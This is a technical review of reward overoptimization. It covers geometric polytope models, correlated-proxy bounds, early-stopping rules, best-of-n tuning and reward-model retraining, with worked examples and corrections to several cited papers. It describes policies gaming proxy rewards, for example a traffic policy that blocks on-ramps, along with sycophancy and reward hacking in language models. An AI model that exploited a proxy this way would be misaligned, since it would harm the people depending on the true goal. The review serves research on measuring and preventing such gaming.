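The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a later stretch were steeper than the one before it. Then a straight line from the start of the earlier stretch to the end of the later one would also be steeper than the earlier stretch. The polytope is convex, so that line lies inside it, and steepest ascent would have followed it instead of the earlier stretch.

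Let φ be the angle between the direction of travel and the proxy's projected vector. The proxy gain per unit of distance is the length of that vector times cos φ. This gain never rises along the path, so φ never shrinks. In the square, φ is zero on the first stretch and 63 degrees on the second. A true reward at angle θ from the proxy can be up to φ + θ from the direction of travel, and it can fall only if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. Early on, φ is small, so true reward can fall only if the proxy is very poor. Later, φ is larger and a smaller θ is enough. A proposed stopping rule is based on this 90-degree condition.

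A particular true reward can fall and then rise again, because the concavity result describes only the risk over all the true rewards that might lie at a given angle. In a cube with proxy reward 3x + 2y + z and true reward 3x − 2y + 2z, optimising the proxy from the centre raises the true reward from 1.5 to 2.67, lowers it to 2.5 while y is still rising, and then raises it to 3.0. The geometry therefore allows more than one turning point, as do calibration curves with several peaks.

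### The same downturn under tilting and best-of-n

Computing exact steepest ascent takes too much computation in large problems, because the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of states. Karwowski and colleagues instead use two training methods that they expect to follow roughly the same path. One, maximal causal entropy, adds a bonus of w times the entropy of the policy's action probabilities in each state. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely, so a large w keeps the policy close to random, while a small w lets training optimize the proxy. The bonus equals a constant minus w times the KL divergence from a uniformly random policy, so this is a form of KL-penalized training.

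In the square, this method gives x = 1/(1 + exp(−2/w)) and y = 1/(1 + exp(−1/w)). As w shrinks, the true reward rises from 0.5 to a peak of 1.09 at w ≈ 0.6 and then declines towards 1.0. The path curves smoothly inside the corner where steepest ascent would turn, so the reward curve has no kink and its peak is lower than the 1.25 reached by steepest ascent.

The square also shows how the geometric account relates to the noise models. If x and y can each be 0 or 1 and the pair counts as one output, the four possible outputs have proxy rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards of 0, −1, 2 and 1. The output with the highest proxy reward has a lower true reward than the one ranked second, so the calibration curve falls at the top. If the base policy picks all four equally often, the true reward under best-of-n peaks at 1.14 when n = 5, then falls towards 1.0 as n increases.

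So the condition for a downturn is the same as in the noise models, but the downturn in the square doesn't come from lucky errors or heavy tails, because the proxy error is always exactly 2y and a distribution over only four outputs has no tails.

The covariance formula for tilting shows the effect of the polytope's face. In this example, the covariance of proxy and true reward is 4x(1 − x) − y(1 − y). As x approaches 1, the policy's first choice almost stops varying, so the positive term shrinks towards zero sooner than the negative one. The remaining variation is mostly in the second choice, which the proxy gets wrong.

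### How often the true reward fell in experiments

Karwowski and colleagues looked for downturns in four kinds of small environment:

- gridworlds of up to 14 by 14 squares, where the agent can move in four directions or wait
- cliff grids, where a step next to the cliff carries a 50% chance of falling in
- processes with 2 to 512 states and randomly drawn transitions
- trees, where each action leads down a branch and some of the leaves lead back to the root

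For each environment, they drew two reward functions at random and set a share of the values to zero. One served as the true reward, and they mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make ten proxies. They trained on each proxy at 27 levels of optimization, starting from a uniformly random policy. The true reward dropped in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points they collected.

They measured each drop by its normalized height. To calculate this, they rescaled the true reward so that the worst possible policy gets 0 and the best gets 1, then subtracted the true reward at full optimization from the highest true reward at any level of optimization. In the square, the true reward ranges from −1 to 2, so the fall from 1.25 to 1.0 under steepest ascent has a normalized height of 0.25/3, or about 0.08.

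The 2023 definition subtracts in the wrong order, which would make every drop negative or zero, although the paper counts drops as values above zero. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) corrected the order in the conference version, but an appendix still uses the old one.

The measure also doesn't match the researchers' description of it as non-zero exactly when the true reward first rises with the proxy and then falls. It is zero for the cube, where the true reward dips and then recovers to a new high, and positive for a true reward that falls from the start.

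To see what affects the drop, they ran further experiments on random processes, varying one property at a time. The drop tended to be larger when the angle between the proxy and true rewards was larger (correlation 0.29). The true reward also tended to peak later when the proxy was closer to it. Both results fit the geometric account, though the angle explains only about 8% of the variation in drop height. This is unsurprising, since in the square, two true rewards at the same angle from the proxy can behave in opposite ways.

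Discounting had a much weaker effect. Agents that discounted the future less had larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.07. On the fitted line, the average drop was about 0.7% of the range from worst to best policy, counting runs with no drop as zero. A downturn doesn't require foresight, because the actions in the square don't affect future states. The number of states made no clear difference.

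The researchers also work through an example with two states, two actions and three rewards. They report a fall in true reward for the proxy R₂ but not for R₁, and say that R₁ is further from the true reward. In their reward tables, however, R₂ is further away, because each entry of R₁ is, up to rounding, the average of the corresponding entries for R₂ and the true reward. With that error corrected, the example supports their account, because the more distant proxy causes the fall.

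### What the geometric model leaves out

The 19.3% figure doesn't measure how often real proxies fail. Nobody designs a proxy by mixing a random function into the true reward, and building the proxies differently would give a different percentage. One commenter on the blog post calls uniformly random rewards an extremely dubious assumption, because random vectors in many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Mixing in proportions from 0 to 1 also covers smaller angles, but the errors still point in random directions. The mistakes of a human designer or a reward model are probably more systematic.

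The model also assumes a finite process with known dynamics, and a reward that adds up over individual steps. A reward model that scores a complete answer can fit this description if each state contains all the text so far, but there are then too many states for anyone to compute the polytope or the angle. The starting point also matters. A uniformly random policy starts well inside the polytope, whereas a trained language model starts near many of its faces because it gives most next words a probability close to zero.

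The model also doesn't include a reward model that learns from data. We expect a better reward model to have a smaller angle to the true reward, but the theory doesn't relate the angle to the number of comparisons or parameters. It therefore can't predict how Gao and colleagues' coefficients change with proxy size.

Another commenter on the post objects that a bounded angle misses the main problem. If a proxy is close to the true reward everywhere, optimizing it gives a nearly optimal result, so the serious cases must be those where the proxy stops being even roughly right. The commenter's examples include a British bounty on dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes, and Soviet factories that met their nail quotas by making huge numbers of tiny, useless nails.

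A proxy reward can be at a small angle to the true reward without being close to it everywhere. Suppose a process has 10,000 state–action pairs, each with a true reward of 1 or −1. If the proxy is off by 10 on one pair and correct on the rest, the angle between the two reward vectors is less than 6 degrees before projection. The proxy is still badly wrong on that pair, and an optimizer may well end up there. The harder problem is knowing the angle before anyone has seen the agent exploit the proxy, so the objection to treating the angle as known is a good one.

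### Measuring agreement where the base policy goes

Designers usually have evidence about a proxy only for familiar behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore defines a proxy as r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. The two rewards can differ by any amount on states and actions the base policy never visits.

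A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so r is analogous to cos θ under a different measure of distance, but the two can differ. In the square, suppose the two actions earn proxy rewards of 1 and −1 in state 1 and 0.5 and −0.5 in state 2, and the true rewards are the same except that the signs in state 2 are reversed. The correlation under a uniformly random policy and cos θ are then both 0.6. Adding 10 to both proxy rewards in state 1 lowers the correlation to about 0.09. The projected angle stays at 53 degrees because the bonus doesn't change which policies are better.

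Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a chatbot and a gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes. In all five, the proxy was correlated with the true reward under a sensible base policy, but optimizing the proxy without restraint lowered the true reward far below its starting level. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was based on total commuting time. The optimized policy had cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

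Occupancy measures also show why penalizing changes in action probabilities can fail. In the insulin simulation, the proxy favoured cheaper treatment. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step had action probabilities close to the base policy's, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. This put the policy's occupancy measure far from the base policy's in the polytope.

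The true reward was −73,400 with the best penalty on action probabilities, slightly worse than the base policy's −72,600, and −47,600 with the best penalty on occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strengths using the true reward, which a developer could not do in practice. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response to each prompt.

### The worst true reward at a given correlation

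The occupancy penalty comes from a lower bound on the true reward. Let p be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations of the proxy under the base policy. Let D be the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. To find D, scale both measures to sum to 1, square the difference for each state–action pair, divide by the base policy's frequency, add up the results and take the square root. Rare behaviour therefore counts for more. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is at least

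(p − D√(1 − r²)) / r.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, look for the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. Their answer gives a tighter bound:

rp − √(1 − r²) × √(D² − p²).

The original derivation uses Lagrange multipliers, but a geometric argument is quicker. After standardizing both rewards, we can write the true reward as r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Suppose the policy has moved a distance D from the base policy, with a component p in the proxy's direction. By Pythagoras, the component perpendicular to the proxy is √(D² − p²). In the worst case, the remainder points opposite to this perpendicular component.

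If we write r as cos θ and p as D cos φ, this bound becomes D cos(φ + θ). It turns negative when φ + θ passes 90 degrees, just as in the polytope. The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues crosses zero at the same point and is lower everywhere else. For the move from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1) in the square, their bound guarantees a gain in true reward of 0.39 and the tighter bound guarantees 0.50. The actual gain is also 0.50, because 2x − y is a worst case among true rewards with that correlation.

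Neither bound shows where true reward peaks. The gain in true reward was 0.75 at (1, 0.75), and a policy can lose a third of that gain without violating either bound. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as ending up with lower true reward than the base policy, so the downturn in the square wouldn't count as reward hacking.

Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximize their worst-case bound and compared them with policies trained using the occupancy penalty. The new policies did better in the worst case, which is what they were trained for, and had similar true rewards. A more independent test used 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic simulations. The new policies' rewards were higher on average and varied less. The method needs a value for r, and Liu and colleagues note that there is no principled way to choose one.

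Both bounds also require the policy to avoid every state and action that the base policy never visits. A correlation measured under the base policy puts no limit on the true reward there, so the worst case is unboundedly bad. The exact occupancy penalty is infinite for these states and actions, which would keep the policy away from them, but in practice a neural network has to estimate the penalty. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the original method still made some of these visits because the network had too little training. Training the network for longer made them much rarer.

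## What stopping rules follow from these models, and what do they cost?

Developers who expect the true reward to rise and then fall want to stop at the peak, but during optimization they see only the proxy reward. A stopping rule therefore needs outside information about how the two rewards relate. In the geometric model, this information is a limit on the angle between them. Other rules use a sample of outputs whose true rewards developers have measured.

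### Stopping when the proxy gain slows

Let θ be the largest angle that a developer thinks possible between the projected proxy and true reward vectors, and let φ be the angle between the direction of travel and the projected proxy vector. Every true reward within θ of the proxy is a candidate. The rule uses the geometric model's 90-degree condition. A step lowers none of the candidates if φ + θ is at most 90 degrees, and lowers at least one if the sum is greater.

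Developers can work out φ from the proxy alone, because the proxy gain per unit of distance is the length of the projected proxy vector times cos φ. The condition φ + θ > 90° is the same as cos φ < sin θ. Karwowski and colleagues therefore advise stopping before the first step for which

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × length of the projected proxy vector,

where the distance is the straight-line distance between the two occupancy measures.

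In the unit-square example, the proxy vector (2, 1) has length 2.24 and is at an angle of 53 degrees to the true reward vector (2, −1). The sine of that angle is 0.8, so the threshold is 2.24 × 0.8 = 1.79. Steepest ascent raises the proxy by 2.24 per unit of distance on its first stretch and by 1.0 on its second. Because 1.0 is below the threshold, a developer who follows the rule stops at the kink between the two stretches, where the true reward is 1.25. Continuing to the end would lower it to 1.0.

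The pseudocode in the 2023 paper appears to reverse this comparison, because its loop continues while the gain is at or below the threshold. In the square, the first stretch gains more than the threshold, so the loop would end immediately and return the starting policy. The paper's formal statement of the rule gives the comparison correctly.

The rule is designed for paths, such as steepest ascent, on which the proxy gain per unit of distance never rises. Every step before the stopping point meets the threshold, so no candidate has fallen by then, but every later step misses the threshold and lowers at least one candidate. The stopping point is therefore the furthest a developer can go and still be sure that no candidate has fallen.

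Karwowski and colleagues also state a stronger result, that the rule picks the policy on the path with the highest worst-case true reward. This holds if the path stops at the first face it reaches, but it can fail at later ones. In the earlier cube example, with proxy reward 3x + 2y + z, a bound of 16 degrees gives a threshold of 1.03. The rule excludes the last stretch of the path because the proxy gains only 1.0 per unit of distance there. But the smallest total gain across the candidate true rewards (taking all their vectors to be as long as the proxy's) rises from 2.49 before that stretch to 2.55 after it. The stretch lowers some candidates, but they had gained more than the worst candidate beforehand.

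### The price of ruling out every fall

Suppose the true reward in the square is 2x + 0.5y. It is about 13 degrees from the proxy, but the developer knows only that the angle is at most 30 degrees. The threshold is then 1.12, so the developer stops at the kink with a true reward of 2.375. Continuing would have raised it to 2.5. The developer has to stop because continuing would have lowered some other reward within 30 degrees of the proxy. With a bound of 13 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.50 and optimization could have continued to the end.

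Losses like this were common when Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in the same small environments as before. The rule prevented every drop in true reward but gave up a lot of true reward on average. The table shows the losses with maximal causal entropy training, and a second training method gave similar results.

| Environment | Average true reward lost | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Random processes | 10% | 0.1% |
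| Trees | 20% | 10% |
| Gridworlds | 29% | 21% |
| Gridworlds with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Cliff grids | 44% | 44% |

On the cliff grids, a quarter of the runs lost more than 70%. Losses tended to be smaller when the angle between the two rewards was small.

Even in runs where the true reward would have dropped, stopping early often lost more reward than it saved. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to these runs, relating the reward lost by stopping to the size of the drop. On that line, stopping was beneficial only if the drop was larger than about 21% of the range between the worst and best policies. The line explains just 23% of the variation, so individual runs could differ widely from it.

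The losses are large because the rule stops optimization when even one candidate falls. Karwowski and colleagues point out that most of the other candidates would still be rising then. They conclude that the rule is most useful where avoiding a fall is essential.

They also derive a limit on how far the stopped policy can fall short of the best one, but it can be very loose. In the square with true reward 2x − y, the limit is 2.41, while the actual shortfall is 0.75 at the kink and only 1.5 even for the starting policy.

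Setting θ too low is more dangerous than setting it too high, because a bound that is even slightly too low can remove all of the protection. If the true reward is 2x − y and the developer assumes an angle of at most 20 degrees, the threshold is 0.76. Both stretches pass, and the true reward falls to 1.0, as it would without a stopping rule. In the square, any bound below about 27 degrees has this effect.

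Another approach is to search all policies for the one with the best worst case, instead of choosing a point on one path. In the square and the cube, we can split a policy's displacement from the centre into a part p along the projected proxy vector and a part q perpendicular to it. The worst candidate's gain is then proportional to

p − q tan θ.

Karwowski and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The worst case is the minimum of many linear functions, so every local maximum is a global maximum. The formula has the same form as the tighter bound that Liu and colleagues derived from correlations, with cos θ in place of the correlation r. In the square with θ = 53°, maximizing this objective gives the policy at the kink. In the cube with θ = 16°, it gives the policy at the end of the path, avoiding the unnecessary stop.

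Developers could also treat the stopping point as a signal to learn more about the true reward. If new evidence reduced θ, they could lower the threshold and continue. Karwowski and colleagues suggest this but leave most of it to future work.

### Tuning the search with labelled outputs

If developers can measure the true reward of some outputs, they can look for the peak directly instead of assuming the worst case. HedgeTune, the algorithm from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, does this using true-reward labels. The labels could come from a stronger model acting as a judge, or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every output.

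For best-of-n, the algorithm treats n as continuous and looks for the point where the true-reward curve has zero slope. The formula for the slope contains the factor 1/n + log u, where u is the winner's quantile. Because log u averages −1/n for the winner, the slope equals the covariance between true reward and log u among winning outputs. While this covariance is positive, higher-ranked winners tend to have higher true reward, and increasing n helps.

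HedgeTune converts the proxy scores of the labelled outputs into quantiles. For a given n, it weights each labelled output by its chance of winning and estimates the slope. It then adjusts n until the estimate is zero and rounds to the nearest whole number. For the earlier calibration curve proportional to u¹²(1 − u), the slope is zero at n = √156, or about 12.5, between the two best whole numbers, 12 and 13.

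The algorithm can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy score). With λ = 5 and two outputs that score 0.9 and 0.5, it picks the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n, and at λ = 0 it is equivalent to sampling once from the base policy.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) find in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that this method's softer choice helps most when the proxy is poor. A large λ is risky because their measure of proxy error grows with λ. When λ is close to zero, the measure equals the mean squared error under the base policy. As λ grows, it rises towards the largest squared error on any output, however rare.

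For soft best-of-n, the slope with respect to λ is again a covariance, now between true reward and proxy quantile. HedgeTune must calculate this covariance within each set of n draws and then average over the sets. The paper's appendix derives this version, but the main text incorrectly gives the covariance over all selected outputs, which also includes differences between sets.

A third method, best-of-Poisson, draws n outputs, where n is one plus a Poisson random variable, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If proxy scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence exceeds that of exponential tilting with the same average proxy reward by at most 0.007 nats. Developers can therefore use it to approximate KL-penalized training at different penalty strengths without training a new model for each one.

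In the experiment with 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, HedgeTune located the peaks for best-of-n and best-of-Poisson. The researchers measured how often the selected summary's true reward was at least 10% higher than a randomly chosen summary's. When the proxy reversed the order of only the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. The test was favourable because the researchers had the true reward of every summary.

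A second experiment used reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In some runs, the researchers added 25% label noise. Each reward model scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, and a larger reward model supplied the true rewards. Soft best-of-n with a suitable λ reached the peak without the later fall in cases where the true reward turned down, and λ = 0 worked best where the proxy was misleading from the start. The researchers present this experiment as evidence that an ordinary search over settings can find a good operating point, so it does not separately test the slope calculation.

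A zero slope also doesn't guarantee the best setting. In the earlier example with two bands of good outputs, the slope is zero at all three turning points. For soft best-of-n, the researchers acknowledge that they can't guarantee a single peak and that their estimates can be numerically unstable. For best-of-n, developers can avoid the problem by using the same labelled outputs to estimate the true reward at every n they might use, then choosing the n with the highest estimate.

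### Capping n and checking the cap

Gui and colleagues take this more direct approach and test it on fresh data. For each combination of task and reward model, they split the prompts in half. On the first half, they check whether the four highest-scoring of each prompt's 32 answers are correct less often than average. If so, they cap n at whichever of eight values between 1 and 32 gave the most correct answers on that half. Otherwise they leave n at 32. They measure the decision's effect on the second half, then swap the halves and repeat.

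The second half is needed because picking the best of eight values tends to favour one that was lucky on the first half. Estimating the result for each n takes no further sampling, because with 32 scored and labelled answers, a formula gives the average result over every possible subset of n answers.

The cap was most useful in the six programming combinations where the top answers did worse than average overall. In those six, it raised the share of correct answers on held-out prompts by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32 (95% interval 5.2 to 13.8). Four of the six gains remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Over all 65 combinations, the average gain was 0.85 points (0.19 to 1.68).

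In four of the six combinations, correctness was highest at n = 1. For those four, the best policy is to ignore the reward model, and developers mainly learn from the audit that the model is unfit for the task. In the other two, correctness peaked at n = 2.

Gui and colleagues also tested soft best-of-n on the same answers, choosing λ on half of the prompts and evaluating it on the other half. It gained 9.2 points on the six combinations and 0.68 points overall. The difference from the cap was too small to be statistically clear. Similar results are expected because λ = 0 and n = 1 both mean picking an answer at random.

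Judging from the overall averages, soft best-of-n lost about 0.2 points on the remaining 59 combinations, where the cap changed almost nothing. This is probably because the researchers chose a λ for every combination, including those with no sign of a problem, so some choices reflected chance differences between the halves. The cap also uses less computation than soft best-of-n, which still draws all 32 answers.

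Pairwise accuracy, a simpler measurement, could have given the same warnings. The cap produced a statistically clear gain in nine of the 130 tests (one for each half of each combination). If we pick one of these nine and one of the other 121 at random, the top-answer comparison ranks the pair correctly 98% of the time, and pairwise accuracy does so 97% of the time. Nine successes are too few to show which measure is better. In all six programming combinations, the reward model's pairwise accuracy was below 54%, so a standard accuracy test would also have shown a problem. But developers can't use pairwise accuracy to choose the cap.

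### What each rule needs

The rules differ most in the outside information they require.

| Rule | Information needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Angle rule | A bound on the angle between the rewards, and the policies' occupancy measures | Stops too soon if the bound is loose and may not protect at all if it is too low |
| HedgeTune | True rewards for a sample of outputs | Can settle on the wrong turning point |
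| Held-out cap | True rewards for many answers to each prompt | Gives no evidence about n beyond the number of answers |
| KL budget that grows with log M | The number of comparisons, M | Does not give the initial budget |

The KL budget from Aouad and colleagues' model requires the least information. But it depends only on how much data the reward model was trained on, so it is the same for a good reward model and a bad one trained on the same number of comparisons.

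The angle rule needs no labels once developers have a bound on the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating this bound from the reward-learning method and the amount of training data, or from expert judgements of the true reward. The second option requires labels, which developers could instead use to look for the peak directly. The rule also needs occupancy measures, which developers can estimate by running the policy many times, but Karwowski and colleagues warn that this may be expensive and noisy.

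Labeling outputs at random is inefficient for the label-based rules. The result at n = 1,000 depends mostly on the top 0.1% of outputs by proxy score, and 1,000 randomly chosen outputs contain only about one of these. Proxy scores are easy to compute, so developers can score a much larger sample and use most of their labels near the top.

This is harder for reinforcement learning, which can turn outputs the base policy almost never produces into common ones. *How to post-train on a surrogate* studies an example with one good output and K bad ones. The proxy overrates every bad output, and each label corrects it only for the output labelled. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely bad outputs, which together make up 1% of what the base policy produces. Even after about 187,000 labels on base-policy outputs, there is at least a 95% chance that enough bad outputs remain uncorrected for strong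 optimization to favour them.

The paper proposes labelling outputs sampled from a policy already optimized against the proxy, with extra weight on outputs that this policy rarely produces. In the example, about 20,000 such labels correct every bad output with 95% probability. A real reward model would generalize from labelled outputs to similar ones, so both numbers are probably too high in practice. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users, corrections based on these samples reduced reward hacking, but those based on base-policy samples did not.

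Correcting the proxy can also yield a higher true reward than stopping early. With the calibration curve proportional to u¹²(1 − u), ordinary best-of-n reaches a true reward of at most 0.68. If developers knew the curve, they could rescore each output with the average true reward at its quantile. Best-of-n would then favour outputs near the 92nd percentile, where the curve peaks, and its true reward would exceed 0.99 at n = 100. The correction works this well only if the curve is accurate for each prompt. If the peak is at the 80th percentile for some prompts and the 99th for others, an averaged curve would favour the wrong outputs for many prompts.

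## How well do these models explain curves from reinforcement learning?

Most of the theory so far describes either best-of-n, which selects from a fixed distribution, or exponential tilting, which is the exact solution to the KL-penalized problem. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model in many small steps, each starting from the policy the previous step produced. The intermediate policies may not be tilted versions of the base policy.

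Reinforcement learning tilts the base policy in one idealized case, where each step maximizes the average proxy reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the current policy. Each step then multiplies every output's probability by exp(η × proxy reward) and rescales. After t steps, the total factor is exp(ηt × proxy reward), which is tilting with λ = ηt. If proxy rewards are normally distributed with variance v under the base policy, the KL divergence from the base policy is λ²v/2, so it grows with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues found roughly this growth when they trained without a KL penalty. They used PPO, which, like the idealized step, discourages large moves away from a recent policy.

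Real training departs from the ideal because all outputs depend on the same network parameters, and because the algorithm learns only from the outputs it samples. Even with a separate adjustable weight for every output, ordinary gradient ascent would follow a different path. It would change the logarithm of each weight in proportion to the output's current probability, so the probability of a rare high-scoring output would rise much more slowly than under tilting.

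### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the outputs and to overoptimize them. Tilting gets the most proxy reward from a given KL divergence, so training that followed the tilted policies would need no more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward. The result is therefore good evidence that their training runs did not pass through the tilted policies.

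Some changes to a policy raise its KL divergence without affecting either the proxy reward or the true reward. For example, suppose the base policy opens 1% of its answers with a certain greeting, and training makes it use that greeting every time. If neither reward depends on the greeting, the change only raises the KL divergence, by log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

Waste of this kind could explain why the peak comes later, but not why a different formula fits. If training wasted a fixed share of every nat, the best-of-n curve would stretch horizontally and still have the form d(α − βd).

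### Where the logarithm comes from

The formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), is related to the best-of-n formula, d(α − βd), through a power law that Gao and colleagues also tried, d(α − βd^γ). The power law is the best-of-n formula when γ = 1, but its best fits for reinforcement learning had small values of γ. For small γ, d^γ is about 1 + γ log d, so the power law is approximately the logarithmic formula with different coefficients. Gao and colleagues preferred the logarithmic formula because it has one fewer coefficient to fit.

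They chose the formula only because it fit the data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to a different kind of training but doesn't derive it either. The theory of Aouad and colleagues gives a square-root rise and a ceiling, with no logarithm of d. In their 2026 experiments, they applied best-of-n and tilting to fixed sets of responses and left policy training to future work, so the experiments don't test the formula.

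Tilting can't produce the logarithmic formula exactly, because the formula has an infinite slope against d at d = 0, while a tilting curve's initial slope is finite as long as the relevant averages are finite. That initial slope equals √2 times the covariance of the two rewards divided by the standard deviation of the proxy.

If gold rewards are normal with standard deviation 1, no policy could follow the formula all the way down to d = 0. The gain at distance d is at most √2 × d, so the formula must fail wherever α − β log d is above √2. This may matter very little in practice. With the made-up values α = 0.6 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 16 nats, and the formula exceeds the limit only below 0.0015 nats.

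### Comparing the methods at the same proxy reward

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. Tilting would also resemble best-of-n on this plot, because both leave the mix of good and bad outputs at each score unchanged. The expected gold reward under each is therefore an average of the same calibration curve, and the two methods differ only in how they spread probability over the scores.

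The remaining differences are harder to explain. At first, reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward than best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak gold reward.

The quadratic calibration curve from earlier correctly predicts a larger gap for tilting, but it wrongly predicts a higher peak for best-of-n. Tilting leaves the variance of the scores unchanged, while best-of-n reduces it. If a calibration curve bends downwards, a wider spread around the same average score lowers the average true reward. With α = 1, β = 0.2 and v = 1, the true reward peaks at 1.25 under tilting and at about 1.34 under best-of-n.

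A likely reason for the higher peak is that reinforcement learning can change the mix of outputs at a given score. For example, a language model might learn a generally better way of answering, which would make good answers more common relative to bad ones among high-scoring answers. None of the theoretical models describes how training would change the mix.

### Why a KL penalty can look like early stopping

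In the exact theory, changing the strength of the KL penalty only moves the policy along a single curve, so a run with a strong penalty should settle at a point that a run with a weaker penalty passes through. The gold rewards in Gao and colleagues' experiments fit this account. At a given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty, so adding a penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

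The proxy rewards do not fit the normal noise model. At the same KL divergence, penalized runs had higher proxy rewards than unpenalized ones, so the two must have produced different policies. The extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward, although the model predicts that a fraction k of it is true reward.

This finding may not generalize, because the researchers saw signs that it was sensitive to training settings. They also could not explain why PPO's built-in limit on how fast the policy changes seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

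### Why larger language models peaked at the same KL

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for the 6-billion-parameter language model as for the 1.2-billion-parameter one, even though the larger model started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same for both models.

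With normal scores and a quadratic calibration curve, the true reward under tilting peaks at a KL divergence of z²/2, where z is the distance from the base policy's average score to the top of the calibration curve, in standard deviations of the score. Suppose z is 3.5 for a small model and 3.0 for a larger one, which starts closer to the top. The larger model then gains about a quarter less, as in the experiment, but its true reward also peaks earlier, at 4.5 nats instead of 6.1.

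The peak would stay in place only if the larger model's scores were also less spread out by the same proportion. That is possible, but a comparison of two language models is a weak basis for a general rule. The researchers suggest that a larger model may imitate the human demonstrations more accurately before optimization starts.

### Retraining the reward model

As explained earlier, the logarithmic formula implies that k′ rounds of retraining add βd log k′ to the gold reward at distance d. This is a strong prediction because it means the highest gold reward is k′ times the single-round peak and occurs at k′ times the distance. Each additional round would therefore raise the peak by as much as the first round achieved.

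Its two assumptions, that α and β stay constant and that distances add up, are both uncertain. A policy that has already improved may have less left to gain, and distances add up only if every round moves the policy in roughly the same direction. Two equal moves at right angles would give a total distance only about 1.4 times the length of one move.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of retraining with a 410-million-parameter language model. In each round, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, trained a new proxy reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold rewards.

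Retraining narrowed the gap between proxy and gold reward over the rounds and improved the gold reward. But the improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. If α and β had stayed constant, later rounds should have helped as much as the first.

Restarting each round from the original policy worked best, but it meant that the distances did not accumulate across rounds. Continuing from the latest policy worked worst, although it is closer to what the formula describes. In those runs, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth.

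These experiments test the formula only imperfectly, though. The formula divides a fixed distance into shorter rounds, whereas Wolf and colleagues ran every round at full length, and the first went far past its peak. They also did not estimate α or β.

Their results support the idea that the fall in gold reward comes partly from outputs unlike the reward model's training data. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats. Reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons prevented this collapse, even though they had no more data than the first reward model. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better still. In every round, however, the distributions of proxy and gold rewards moved apart again at high KL divergence.

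### Rarely compared answers

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) argue in *Iterative Data Smoothing* that overoptimization happens because some answers appear in very few of the comparisons that a reward model learns from.

Their example has three possible answers, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the first answer beats either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset compares the first answer with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The third answer has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison.

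Standard training fits the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. If the third answer won its only comparison, which was against the first answer, then raising its reward further above the first answer's always makes that label more probable, so no finite gap fits best. Strong optimization then selects the third answer, whose true reward is 0.

More data does not remove the problem if the extra comparisons also rarely include the third answer. Suppose each of n comparisons includes it with probability 1/n. For large n, there is about a 37% chance that it appears exactly once, and about a 10% chance that it appears exactly once and wins. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound of 9%.

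The true reward can rise before it falls if the overrated answer is rare in the base policy as well as in the data. Suppose the base policy gives the first two answers 49.5% each and the third 1%, and reward-model training stops when the learned rewards are 1, 0 and 3. Tilting then raises the true reward from 0.50 to 0.66 at λ = 1.1 (0.3 nats), before lowering it to 0.11 at λ = 3 (3.8 nats).

This mechanism could be one reason proxy errors are larger for some outputs than for others. It may also explain why developers often train reward models for only one or two passes through the data. If all answers start with equal rewards, then after one gradient step an answer's reward relative to the others depends on its wins minus its losses, so an answer with only one comparison can't get far ahead.

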